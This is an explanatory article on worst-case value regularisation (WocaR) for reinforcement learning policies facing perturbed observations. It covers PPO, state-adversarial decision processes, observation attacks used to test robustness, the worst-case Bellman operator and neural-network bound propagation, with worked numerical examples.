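# Worst-case value regularisation: training policies that keep their reward under noisy observations

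## Policies that act on noisy observations

Worst-case value regularisation is a group of training methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The program acts according to a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps an observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. A policy that does well on accurate observations can lose most of its reward on slightly wrong ones. These methods estimate the lowest return the policy could get under any observation error of limited size, and add that estimate to the training objective so that training raises the worst-case return along with the ordinary reward. The main example is WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), which Liang, Sun and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022).

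### Rewards, values and advantages

Researchers usually write a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward at every step. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next, so the route by which the system arrived there makes no difference. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards:

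$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A small robot is on a narrow ledge. At each step it can drive straight, which earns 1 point and leaves it on the ledge, or turn, which earns nothing and ends the run with a fall. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the policy chooses each action with probability 0.5.

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under the policy. On the ledge, the robot has an even chance of earning a point and facing the same situation one step later, so V = 0.5 × (1 + 0.9V), which gives V ≈ 0.91. A policy that always drove straight would have a value of 10. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. Driving straight has an action value of 1 + 0.9 × 0.91 ≈ 1.82, and turning has an action value of 0. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better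 an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. It is +0.91 for driving straight and −0.91 for turning.

### How PPO limits each update

A policy-gradient algorithm changes the network's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. The hard part is deciding how much to change the policy. The algorithm collects a batch of experience with the current policy and reuses it for several updates, but the batch becomes less reliable for computing updates as the new policy moves further from the one that collected it.

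Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the answer that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed. For each action in the batch PPO computes a probability ratio, the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

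The ratio starts at 1. PPO then maximises the average over the batch of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{clip}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{clip}})\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where Â is an estimate of the advantage and ε_clip, the clipping range, is a small number such as 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 by 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 by 0.8.

On the ledge, driving straight starts with a probability of 0.5 and has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more probable. When the probability reaches 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 and the objective becomes flat, so the gradient from that sample is zero. By then the probability of turning has fallen to 0.4, a ratio of 0.8, where the term for turning becomes flat too. One batch therefore moves the policy from 50/50 to about 60/40, although the best policy would never turn. The next batch starts from 60/40 with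 all ratios back at 1.

Taking the minimum in the formula lets PPO correct movement in the wrong direction. If a bad update has pushed the probability of driving straight down to 0.3, a ratio of 0.6, the clipped term is flat and provides no gradient to reverse the change. The unclipped term is lower, so the minimum selects it, and its slope pushes the probability back up. PPO therefore ignores a change in the ratio only where the change would raise the objective. The limit is still soft because all states share the same weights, so updates for other samples can push a ratio outside the clipping range. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, an explicit cap on policy change that PPO's predecessor, TRPO, enforced with second-order calculations that took more compute.

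Schulman and colleagues tested how much the limit matters on seven simulated robotics tasks, training for a million steps on each with three random seeds. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. The same objective without clipping or any other penalty averaged −0.39, because its policies did far worse than random ones on one task, HalfCheetah.

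PPO has to estimate the advantages, so it trains a second network, the critic, to predict V(s). The estimated advantage is the reward collected over a stretch of steps, plus the critic's discounted prediction for the state at the end of the stretch, minus its prediction for the state at the start. The critic in ordinary PPO therefore scores states and not actions, which complicates both attacking and defending a PPO policy.

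### A box around each observation

Nothing so far separates the state from what the policy observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, separated them by adding one element to the decision process, an attacker that stands between the environment and the policy. They called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step runs as follows:

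1. The environment is in a true state s.
2. The attacker replaces s by some ŝ from a permitted set B(s).
3. The policy picks its action from ŝ, that is, from π(· | ŝ).
4. The environment computes the reward and the next state from the true s and the chosen action.

The attacker can lower the return only by getting the policy to take an action suited to some other state, because it cannot move the robot or alter the rewards. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that navigates by GPS. An error in the reported position does not move the car, but a route planned from the wrong position may lead it into a wall.

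In their experiments the permitted set is a box:

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

The norm in this formula takes the largest difference in any single component, so every number in the observation may be off by up to ε in either direction at the same time. This ε is the perturbation radius, which many papers call the attack budget, and it is unrelated to PPO's ε_clip. The full radius is available at every step, regardless of how much the attacker used earlier. For simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues apply the box to normalised states, which puts joint angles and velocities on a comparable scale.

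The term robust reinforcement learning is also used for some related problems that need different tools. In a robust Markov decision process, the environment's dynamics vary, for instance through changes in a robot's mass or friction, while the policy sees the true state. In a partially observable decision process, observations are imperfect but follow fixed probabilities, which cannot represent an error chosen to do damage.

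A toy environment in the same paper shows how much damage misdirection alone can do. It has three states, and the best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. When the environment is in the first state, the attacker reports the second state, and otherwise it reports the first. The policy then takes the wrong action in every state and earns no reward. A policy that acts at random does better because its actions do not depend on the observation.

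### Noise, bias and deliberate attack

Most kinds of real observation error involve no opponent. Random sensor noise changes from step to step, so an error that pushes the robot left may soon be offset by one that pushes it right. A systematic error, such as one from a badly calibrated gauge, pushes the robot the same way at every step, and its effects can build up. A deliberate attacker chooses the error according to the situation. It may do little for most of a run, then misreport the robot's position when a small mistake would tip it off the ledge.

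Designing for the worst error covers all of these. Each kind of error amounts to a rule for choosing ŝ from the box, given the true state. The worst-case value is the policy's expected return under the most damaging rule, so no other rule can bring the expected return below it. Random noise mixes many rules, so the expected return under it is an average over those rules and cannot be lower than the return under the worst of them. The bound also holds for sensor drift, where the error depends on what happened earlier. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) builds on the fact that, from the attacker's side, a fixed policy and its environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process, in which remembering the past brings no extra benefit.

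The worst-case value is a lower bound on the policy's reward only if the errors stay inside the box of radius ε. Gaussian sensor noise has no upper limit, so some readings will fall outside any radius, and mud on a camera can make a few pixels wrong by far more than ε. Even when the bound holds, a policy that faces only random noise may do much better than its worst-case value. A designer who trains for the worst case then gives up reward for protection that the policy will seldom need.

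### Five ways to test a policy

Researchers test a trained policy against noisy observations by holding it fixed and measuring its attacked return, which is the return it gets while a particular attacker perturbs the observations. Five attackers recur in this literature.

Random noise is the mildest. It draws each error at random from the box and takes no account of the policy or the rewards.

The maximal action difference attack (MAD), from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, searches the box at each step for the observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities. For a typical PPO policy, which draws its action from a bell curve around a mean, this means moving the mean as far as possible. MAD does not take reward into account, so the largest change it finds may not be the most harmful.

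Robust Sarsa (RS), from the same paper, does take reward into account. PPO's critic cannot score individual actions, so the attack first learns an action-value function for the fixed policy from the policy's runs, with a penalty that keeps its values from changing sharply when an action changes slightly. The attack then follows the function's gradient to an observation that leads the policy to a low-value action.

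SA-RL, the learned attack from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy to attack the first. The second policy sees the true state, outputs a perturbation to the first policy's observation, and receives the negative of the first policy's reward. This method doesn't need access to the first policy's weights, and in principle it can find the strongest possible attacker. In practice, the perturbation has as many dimensions as the observation, which makes learning very hard when observations are images.

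PA-AD, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), makes that problem smaller by splitting it in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the direction in which to push the policy's action. An "actor" then uses the policy's own network to compute an observation in the box that pushes the action that way. In an Atari game, the director works with at most 18 possible actions, whereas SA-RL would have to produce an entire image.

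The learned attacks have an advantage over MAD and RS because they plan ahead. Sun and colleagues call an attacker myopic if it only spoils the current action. A stronger attacker may allow a step that looks harmless because it leads towards a trap later. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) still used RS, SA-RL and PA-AD as its test attacks.

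### What happens to an ordinary policy

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged body that earns reward for running forward, and each observation consists of 17 numbers. Liang and colleagues trained a policy on it using ordinary PPO with no protection, then attacked the policy at a perturbation radius of 0.15. The scores are undiscounted sums of reward over an episode, averaged over 50 episodes.

| Observations | Average episode reward | Standard deviation |
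|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7117 | 98 |
| Random noise | 5486 | 1378 |
| MAD | 1836 | 866 |
| RS | 489 | 758 |
| SA-RL | −660 | 218 |
| PA-AD | −356 | 407 |

Under random noise, the policy's return is about 23 per cent below its natural return, the return it gets from correct observations. The standard deviation is also 14 times as large, so some episodes must go much worse than the average, but someone who tested only with random noise might still call the loss tolerable. Under PA-AD, with errors no larger than those the random test allows, the return falls from 7117 to −356. A negative return on this task can mean that the body is running backwards. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments on HalfCheetah, the learned attack had this effect, while RS brought the body nearly to a standstill with a small positive reward.

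These failures are partly due to the neural network, since small changes to an image can fool image classifiers too. But the same 2021 paper also shows the problem in a grid world where the policy is a lookup table, not a network, and the attacker can only report a cell next to the true one. The policy reaches its goal when observations are correct, but repeatedly walks into a trap under attack. This failure comes from the policy's fragile route, so smoothing a network would not have fixed it.

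In the table, SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD, even though Liang and colleagues describe PA-AD as the strongest existing attack. They trained 100 attackers of each learned kind and reported the lowest score. Still, every attack is a search that can miss the worst case, so a stronger attacker than any they trained may exist. An attacked return of −660 shows that the policy can do at least that badly, but its worst-case return may be lower.

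## What the worst-case value of a policy is

The worst-case value does not depend on which attackers the researchers happened to train. It is the expected discounted return of a fixed policy under the strongest attacker the perturbation radius allows. Let h(s) be the observation from the box B(s) that an attacker h reports in state s, and let π(s) be the action that a deterministic policy takes on observing s. The worst-case value is then

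$$V^{\pi}_{\text{wc}}(s) = \min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R\big(s_t, \pi(h(s_t))\big)\ \Big|\ s_0 = s\Big]$$

The expectation averages over chance events in the environment, which the attacker does not control. For example, if a gust of wind topples a robot in one run out of ten, the attacker cannot choose which run.

The worst-case action value, Q_wc(s, a), is the worst-case value when the agent takes action a in state s and the attacker can interfere only from the next state onwards. Training needs this version to compare actions by how much reward the policy could still lose after each one.

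### A narrow path and a wide path

An agent chooses between a narrow path, which gives a reward of 0, and a wide path, which gives a reward of −1. One step later it either keeps straight or swerves, and the run ends. The discount factor is 0.9. On both paths, the policy keeps straight when its observation is correct, but some allowed observation makes it swerve. No allowed observation changes its choice of path.

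| | Narrow path | Wide path |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for choosing the path | 0 | −1 |
| Next reward if the agent keeps straight | 10 | 10 |
| Next reward if the agent swerves | −100 | 5 |
| Natural value | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| Worst-case value | 0 + 0.9 × (−100) = −90 | −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 |

Ordinary training favours the narrow path, whose natural value is higher by 1. If the designer adds w times the worst-case value to the natural value, the narrow path scores 9 − 90w and the wide path scores 8 + 3.5w. The wide path then scores higher once w exceeds 1/93.5, or about 0.011. Such a small weight is enough because the paths' worst-case values differ by 93.5, while their natural values differ by only 1.

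A weighted average, with weight 1 − w on the natural value and w on the worst case, has almost the same threshold. Here w can be read as the probability that the strongest attacker is present throughout the run. A designer who puts that probability above about 1.1 per cent should expect more reward from the wide path.

The example also assumes that the attacker cannot mislead the agent at the first choice. If it could, the attacker would send an agent that preferred the wide path down the narrow one, and the worst-case value would still be −90. If training made the policy keep straight on the narrow path under every allowed observation, that path's worst-case value would rise to 9 and it would again be the better choice. A policy can therefore raise its worst-case value by going where mistakes lose less reward, or by becoming harder to mislead.

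### The attacker's own decision process

The definition calls for a minimum over all attackers, and there are far too many to try one by one. A problem with 100 states and five allowed observations in each has 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic attackers. The search is unnecessary because attacking a fixed policy is itself an ordinary Markov decision process. Zhang and colleagues construct that process in their 2020 paper as follows:

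- The states are the true states of the original problem.
- The attacker's action in state s is the false observation ŝ that it reports.
- The probability of each next state is an average over the actions the policy might take on seeing ŝ, weighted by the policy's probabilities for them.
- The attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Any observation outside the box brings a penalty so large that no later gain could make up for it.

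Standard results about decision processes then apply. When the states and actions are finite, some deterministic attacker is the strongest from every starting state, so the minimum in the definition does not require a different attacker for each state.

For a problem with two states, Liang and colleagues plot the policy's value in one state against its value in the other, for every possible attacker. The points fill a region, and the strongest attacker is at its lower left corner, where both values are lowest. Many regions have no such corner. For example, the lowest point of a disc is different from its leftmost point.

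The construction also works for attackers with other aims. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses it for one attacker that maximises a policy's reward and another that maximises its safety cost, and proves that some optimal attacker of each kind is deterministic.

### The worst-case Bellman operator

Since false observations do harm only through the policy's actions, Liang and colleagues replace the search over observations with a search over the reachable actions, the actions that some allowed observation would lead the policy to take:

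$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s, \pi) = \{a : \pi(\hat{s}) = a \text{ for some } \hat{s} \in B(s)\}$$

Their worst-case Bellman operator takes any table of action values Q and produces a new one:

$$(\underline{\mathcal{T}}^{\pi} Q)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s', \pi)} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Each update sets an action's table entry to the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the worst action the attacker could cause in the next state. Repeating the update carries the effect of later attacks back to earlier choices. Once the entries stop changing, the worst-case value of a state is the lowest entry among the actions the attacker could cause there.

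In the two-path example, this takes two rounds if every entry starts at 0. The first application gives 10 for keeping straight on either path, −100 for swerving on the narrow path and 5 for swerving on the wide one. Choosing the narrow path gets 0 and choosing the wide path gets −1, because the next-state values are still 0. The second application uses the new values and gives −90 for choosing the narrow path and 3.5 for choosing the wide one, and a third application changes nothing.

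With a perturbation radius of zero, the only reachable action in each state is the one the policy would take anyway, so the operator computes the natural action value. A larger radius can add reachable actions but cannot remove any, so the minimum can only stay the same or fall. For the same reason, a set that wrongly includes some unreachable actions can make the value too low but never too high. This matters because the exact set is hard to compute for a neural network.

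### Why the calculation converges

In a task without an end, the entries in the table depend on one another in loops, so it is not obvious that applying the operator repeatedly will converge. Liang and colleagues prove that it does by showing that the operator is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the distance between any two tables by at least a fixed factor.

Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two tables, and let d be the largest difference between them at any state and action. We apply the operator to both and compare the results for one state s and action a.

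1. Both results contain the same reward R(s, a), so it cancels. What remains is γ times the average, over next states s′, of the difference between the two minima.
2. The two minima differ by at most d. To see this, let b be the reachable action where Q₂ is lowest. The minimum of Q₁ cannot exceed Q₁(s′, b), which is at most Q₂(s′, b) + d, and this equals the minimum of Q₂ plus d. Exchanging the tables gives the same limit in the other direction.
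3. An average of differences that are each at most d is also at most d.
4. The discount factor multiplies this average, so the two results differ by at most γd.

The argument holds for every state and action, which gives

$$\|\underline{\mathcal{T}}^{\pi} Q_1 - \underline{\mathcal{T}}^{\pi} Q_2\|_\infty \le \gamma\, \|Q_1 - Q_2\|_\infty$$

(Their printed proof has a wrong sign in its first line. The next line corrects it, and the result stands.)

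Because γ is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem applies. The operator leaves exactly one table unchanged, and applying it repeatedly converges to that table from any starting point. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 100 falls below 1 within 44 applications. With γ = 0.99, this can take up to 459 applications.

Steps 1 to 4 would work for any fixed set of actions in each state, so they don't yet show that this table holds the worst-case action values. In the attacker's decision process, the strongest attacker is strongest from every state. When it reaches s′, its best move is therefore to make the policy take the reachable action with the lowest worst-case action value, then continue in the same way. This means the true worst-case action values satisfy the equation, and since only one table can satisfy it, this table holds those values.

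### What the operator assumes

Taking the minimum over actions is correct only for a deterministic policy. For example, the robot on the ledge drives straight or turns with equal probability whatever it observes. False observations cannot change those probabilities, so its worst-case value equals its natural value of about 0.91. Taking the minimum over its possible actions would instead give 0, the value it would have if it always turned.

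Against a random policy, the attacker chooses an observation and thereby a whole set of action probabilities. The minimum then has to go outside the average over actions, as it does in the operator of Zhang and colleagues:

$$(\mathcal{L}V)(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

This operator is also a contraction. Andam and colleagues give both kinds of equation as background, and the two kinds agree when the policy is deterministic.

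PPO trains a random policy, but Liang and colleagues define the worst-case value for the deterministic policy that the designer deploys after training. That policy takes the mean of the bell curve when actions are continuous and the most probable action when they are discrete, so it differs slightly from the random policy that collects the training data.

The operator also assumes a memoryless attacker, which limits the attacker only if the policy itself remembers earlier observations. One false observation can then change the policy's actions several steps later, so the attacker's decision process has to include the policy's memory in its state.

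The last assumption is that the observations can be disturbed by up to the same fixed radius at every step. Some real disturbances occur less often. An attacker who could falsify only ten readings in a run would have to decide when to use them, so the state would need to include the number left. Ignoring this limit would still give a valid lower bound on the policy's value, but the bound may be much too low.

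### No policy need be best in every state

So far the policy has been fixed, but a designer wants to find the policy with the highest worst-case value. In an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, some policy is at least as good as every other from every starting state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls such a policy uniformly optimal and notes that most algorithms return one. But Zhang and colleagues proved that, against the strongest attacker, there may be no such policy among those that act on the current observation alone.

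Their counterexample is the three-state environment in which misdirection reduced the best ordinary policy's reward to zero. Action 1 stays in the current state, and action 2 moves to the next state in a ring. Staying gives a reward of 1 in states 2 and 3, and moving gives a reward of 1 in state 1. The attacker may report any state in place of any other, and the discount factor is 0.99.

| Policy | Worst-case value in state 1 | In state 2 | In state 3 |
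|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for correct observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Either action with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The other five deterministic policies also score 0 in every state. Each of them takes action 1 on some observations and action 2 on others, so the attacker can always report a state that leads to the wrong action. The random policy beats every deterministic policy in state 1, although randomness never gives an advantage in an ordinary decision process.

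Always taking action 1 is best in states 2 and 3, where it earns 100, but it earns nothing in state 1. A policy that was best in every state would have to earn 100 in states 2 and 3 and also something in state 1, so it would have to take action 2 at least sometimes when it observed state 1. But then the attacker could report state 1 when the true state was 2 or 3. The policy would sometimes move when it should stay, and its values in those states would fall below 100.

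Training is still useful despite this result, because a designer who knows how often runs start in each state can rank policies by their average value over those states. If the three states are equally likely, always taking action 1 averages about 67 and the random policy averages 50. PPO maximises an average of this kind.

In an ordinary decision process, switching to a better action in one state cannot make the policy worse in another. The designer loses this guarantee under attack, because the attacker may be able to trigger the new action in a different state, where it does harm.

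A policy with memory may do better, because it can check a reading against what came before. Zhang and colleagues consider such policies in their 2021 paper and point out that partially observable problems typically require them.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) instead restricts the problem by assuming that the true state and every allowed false observation share the same best action. Under that assumption a best policy does exist, and it is the ordinary optimal policy, so robustness does not reduce natural return. The paper argues that exceptions are rare in real environments. That seems reasonable for faint pixel noise in a video game, which leaves the scene recognisable, but less so for a robot near a ledge, where a small change in position can change the best action.

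### Similar measures that answer different questions

A **robust Markov decision process** takes the worst case over transition probabilities, such as the chance that the agent slips on ice on the narrow path while trying to go straight. A policy that ignored its observations would be protected from false readings but could still slip on the ice.

The designer of a robust decision process also specifies the possible transitions in advance, whereas the harm that false observations can do depends on the policy. This difference affects which optimal policies exist. Grand-Clément shows that robust decision processes do have uniformly optimal policies under a condition called rectangularity, which lets the worst transitions in each state vary independently of those in other states. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) proves a related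 result for long-run average reward, that policies without memory do as well as policies with memory when the relevant Bellman equation has a solution.

**Conditional value at risk** is the average return over the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. It usually measures the effect of bad luck in the environment. With correct observations, every run on the narrow path has a return of 9, so the average of the worst tenth is also 9, while the worst-case value is −90.

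The two measures can also differ in the other direction. Suppose a policy always pulls a lever that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, whatever it observes. In the worst tenth of runs, half get −100 and half get 10, so their average is −45. The attacker can't change the policy's action or the odds, so the worst-case value equals the average over all runs, 4.5.

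**One-step bounds on action values** allow for an error in the current observation but assume that later observations are correct. Liang and colleagues object that an action can look safe by this measure and still lead to a state where the next attack is disastrous. In the narrow path example, no observation error can mislead the agent at the first choice, so the one-step bounds equal the natural values, 9 and 8. The narrow path therefore gets the higher bound, although its worst-case value is −90.

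A myopic attacker that uses natural action values makes the same mistake. Suppose it could mislead the first choice of a policy that prefers the wide path. It would leave the agent on that path, because the path's natural value of 8 is lower than the alternative's 9, and would reduce the return only to 3.5 instead of −90.

**The lowest value the critic gives to any false observation** can be lower than the policy's worst-case value. It is a convenient shortcut with PPO, whose critic already scores states, but the critic predicts what would happen if the observation were true. Suppose an agent is on the wide path, where keeping straight gives a reward of 10. The critic gives its lowest value, −40, to an allowed observation that places the agent at the edge of the narrow path. If the policy keeps straight on every observation in the box, the agent still collects 10, so its worst-case value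 in that state is 10.

This shortcut can also miss real danger. A false observation might show a path that bends left, which the critic values at 10 because turning left would be correct there. If the true path is straight and narrow, the agent loses 100 in reward by turning left. Zhang and colleagues attribute the typically poor performance of attacks that search for the lowest critic value against PPO to this mismatch. To measure the damage, a critic has to score the action caused by the false observation as taken in the agent's true state.

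## How the worst-case value is estimated during training

The worst-case Bellman operator updates a table with an entry for every state and action, but a simulated robot has far too many states for this. Liang and colleagues replace the table with a neural network, the worst-case critic, which takes a true state and an action and predicts the worst-case action value. PPO also keeps its ordinary critic, which estimates the natural value, so training involves the policy network and two critic networks.

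The worst-case critic learns from steps that the policy has already taken. Each record contains a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The observations in these records are correct, because no attacker takes part while the policy collects them. Instead, for each recorded next state, the algorithm calculates which actions an attacker could have caused there and the lowest return any of them would lead to.

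### One update of the worst-case critic

For each record, the update has five steps:

1. Compute a lower and an upper limit on the policy's action over all observations in the box around s′.
2. Treat every action between the limits as reachable.
3. Find the action â in this set for which the critic predicts the lowest value in the true state s′.
4. Form the target, r + γQ(s′, â), where Q is the critic's prediction. If the run ended at s′, the target is just r.
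5. Adjust the critic's weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the critic's prediction for (s, a).

Suppose a policy observes two numbers, x and y, and its mean action is 2x − y. In the next state, x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, so the policy's mean action on a correct observation is 0.8. With a perturbation radius of 0.1, the observed x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and the observed y anything from 0.1 to 0.3. The reachable actions therefore range from 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 to 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.

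Suppose also that the critic currently predicts a value of 12 − 10a for action a in this state. Its prediction is 4 for the policy's usual action and falls to 1 at a = 1.1, the worst action in the interval. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Without an attacker, the target would be 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

In PPO for continuous control, the policy is usually a normal distribution over actions whose spread does not depend on the observation, as in the experiments of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020). A false observation can therefore change only the mean action, so only the mean needs bounds.

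When the actions are discrete, the policy network scores each action, and the policy takes the one with the highest score. The algorithm computes lower and upper limits on every score. It can rule out an action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit, because the other action always scores higher. Suppose the score for braking lies in [2, 4], the score for turning left in [3, 5] and the score for turning right in [0, 2.5]. Turning left always scores at least 3, so no allowed observation can cause a right turn, but one might cause braking. If the critic predicts 6 for turning left, −5 for braking and −50 for turning right, the target uses −5, the lower value of the two remaining actions.

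*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* used the same test of possible actions to evaluate a policy. Its "greedy worst-case reward" comes from runs in which the policy takes the worst of these actions at each step. This attack is myopic and needs new runs in the environment, while Liang and colleagues' critic reuses old ones.

With discrete actions, the algorithm finds the worst one by trying them all. With continuous actions, it starts somewhere between the limits and takes 50 small steps in the direction that lowers the critic's prediction. Liang and colleagues report that this search takes about 1.68 seconds for a batch of 128 and accounts for 18 per cent of total training time.

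### Bounding the output of a neural network

The function 2x − y was easy to bound because it is linear. A policy network is a chain of linear functions with a simple nonlinear function between them, often relu(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Interval bound propagation sends the whole box through the network one layer at a time, keeping a lower and an upper limit for each number. At a linear layer, the lower limit of the output is computed from the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. The upper limit is computed the opposite way. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so the algorithm applies it to both limits. The final limits are guaranteed to contain every output the box can produce.

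Interval bounds may also be much too wide. For example, relu(x) − relu(x) is always 0. But at x = 1 with a radius of 0.1, each relu lies in [0.9, 1.1], so interval arithmetic bounds the difference by [0.9 − 1.1, 1.1 − 0.9] = [−0.2, 0.2]. It treats the two terms as independent even though both come from the same x, so it allows one to be high while the other is low.

This loss builds up with depth. Each linear layer multiplies an interval's half-width by the sum of the absolute weights. For 2x − y that sum is 3, so an input error of 0.1 becomes an output error of 0.3. A second layer with the same sum could increase it to 0.9, even if most of the errors actually cancelled.

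Convex relaxation computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a network's output over a whole set of inputs, and interval propagation is the form that takes the least compute. A tighter form bounds each relu by straight lines, so the bounds can reflect how different parts of the network depend on the same input. For example, when x is within 0.1 of 1, relu(x) equals x, so this form computes relu(x) − x as x − x = 0, which is exact.

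The lines cannot match the bend in relu at x = 0. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, relu(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 0.05. Subtracting these lines bounds the difference by [−0.05, 0.05]. This is half as wide as the [−0.1, 0.1] that interval propagation would give, but the true difference is 0.

Liang and colleagues report using auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that computes linear bounds of this kind for general neural networks, for their continuous tasks. They describe combining interval propagation with a backward pass, which traces how the output depends on each layer, back to the input. They say that efficient relaxations take only a constant factor more computation than running the policy once.

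When an action has several components, exact limits on each one can still allow combinations that no attacker can cause. Suppose two wheels always receive the same speed, and false observations can move that speed between 0.4 and 0.6. The box formed by the two wheels' limits also includes a left speed of 0.4 with a right speed of 0.6, which would turn the vehicle. If turning is dangerous, the worst-case critic will use the value of this impossible action.

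### When the estimate is a true lower bound

Such extra actions make the estimate lower, which is the safe direction. This can be shown with the operator's own properties. Call the operator with the enlarged action sets T̂, and start with the table of true worst-case action values, Q_wc. The ordinary worst-case operator leaves this table unchanged. T̂ takes each minimum over at least as many actions, so it can only lower the entries or leave them alone:

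$$\hat{T} Q_{\text{wc}} \le Q_{\text{wc}}$$

Lowering entries in a table never raises any entry in the table that T̂ produces from it. Applying T̂ repeatedly therefore gives a sequence of tables whose entries never increase. Because T̂ is also a contraction, the sequence converges to the one table that T̂ leaves unchanged, and every entry in that table is at or below the corresponding entry in Q_wc.

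The argument relies on three premises: the set contains every reachable action, the algorithm finds the exact minimum over that set, and the critic exactly matches the table the updates converge to.

**The set contains every reachable action.** Interval propagation and linear relaxation satisfy this premise for a network whose only input is the current observation. If a network has memory, earlier false observations may also have changed that memory. Liang and colleagues describe the network in their PPO experiments as an LSTM, which carries memory from one step to the next, but their pseudocode computes limits only for errors in the next observation. If the memory comes from a run with correct observations, the set can miss actions that an earlier attack has made possible.

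The perturbation radius also grows slowly during training. Until it reaches its final size, the action sets cover only the smaller radius, so the estimate does not account for larger errors.

A valid lower bound may be too low to be useful. In the two-path example, the narrow path has a worst-case value of 9 once no allowed observation can make the policy swerve. If loose limits still include swerving, the estimate stays at −90, and training to raise it may push the policy onto the wide path for no benefit. Liang and colleagues suggest tighter relaxation as one way to improve their method.

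For costs, the direction of the bound changes. If the attacker wants the highest cost, the minimum over actions becomes a maximum, and extra actions can only raise a maximum. The estimate from the enlarged action set should therefore be an upper bound on the worst-case cost, which is again the safe direction. *TCRL* (2026) applies the enlarged action set to the worst-case value of a safety cost but calls the result a lower bound.

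One premise is that the search finds the exact minimum. Trying every discrete action satisfies this, but gradient descent over continuous actions may not, because it can stop at a local minimum that isn't the lowest. Liang and colleagues report that 50 steps reach a good solution, and argue that the search is usually easy because the set of reachable actions is small. That is plausible, but a search that has stopped improving may still have missed the lowest point.

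A missed minimum makes the target too high, and later updates pass the error back to earlier states. If every search misses the minimum by at most δ, the resulting values can be too high by up to

$$\frac{\gamma \delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The bound is 49.5 when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.5. It is pessimistic, since few searches will miss by the full amount, but it shows why small errors matter in long tasks.

The critic is a neural network fitted to a limited number of records, so the premise that it is exact never strictly holds. Its estimates can be too high or too low.

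Taking a minimum over uncertain predictions tends to give a value that is too low. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and the critic's prediction for each is independently and equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The lower prediction is 4 in three cases out of four and 6 in the other, so it averages 4.5.

The estimate can instead be too high when a danger is unfamiliar. If the policy has never swerved on the narrow path, the critic has not been trained on the reward of −100. It may predict a value near 10 for swerving because keeping straight earned 10. The estimate for choosing the path is then near 9, when the worst-case value is −90. PPO's random choices during training help the critic learn about actions close to the mean, but the interval of reachable actions can extend well beyond those.

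The critic's targets also depend on its own estimates, so they move whenever the critic changes. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) restates WocaR with a separate target critic, a copy that the algorithm updates only periodically. This can make training steadier, but it does not correct errors caused by missing data.

If every prediction differs from its exact target by at most 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the accumulated error can reach 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Training reduces the average squared error on the records, but this does not limit the largest error over all states and actions.

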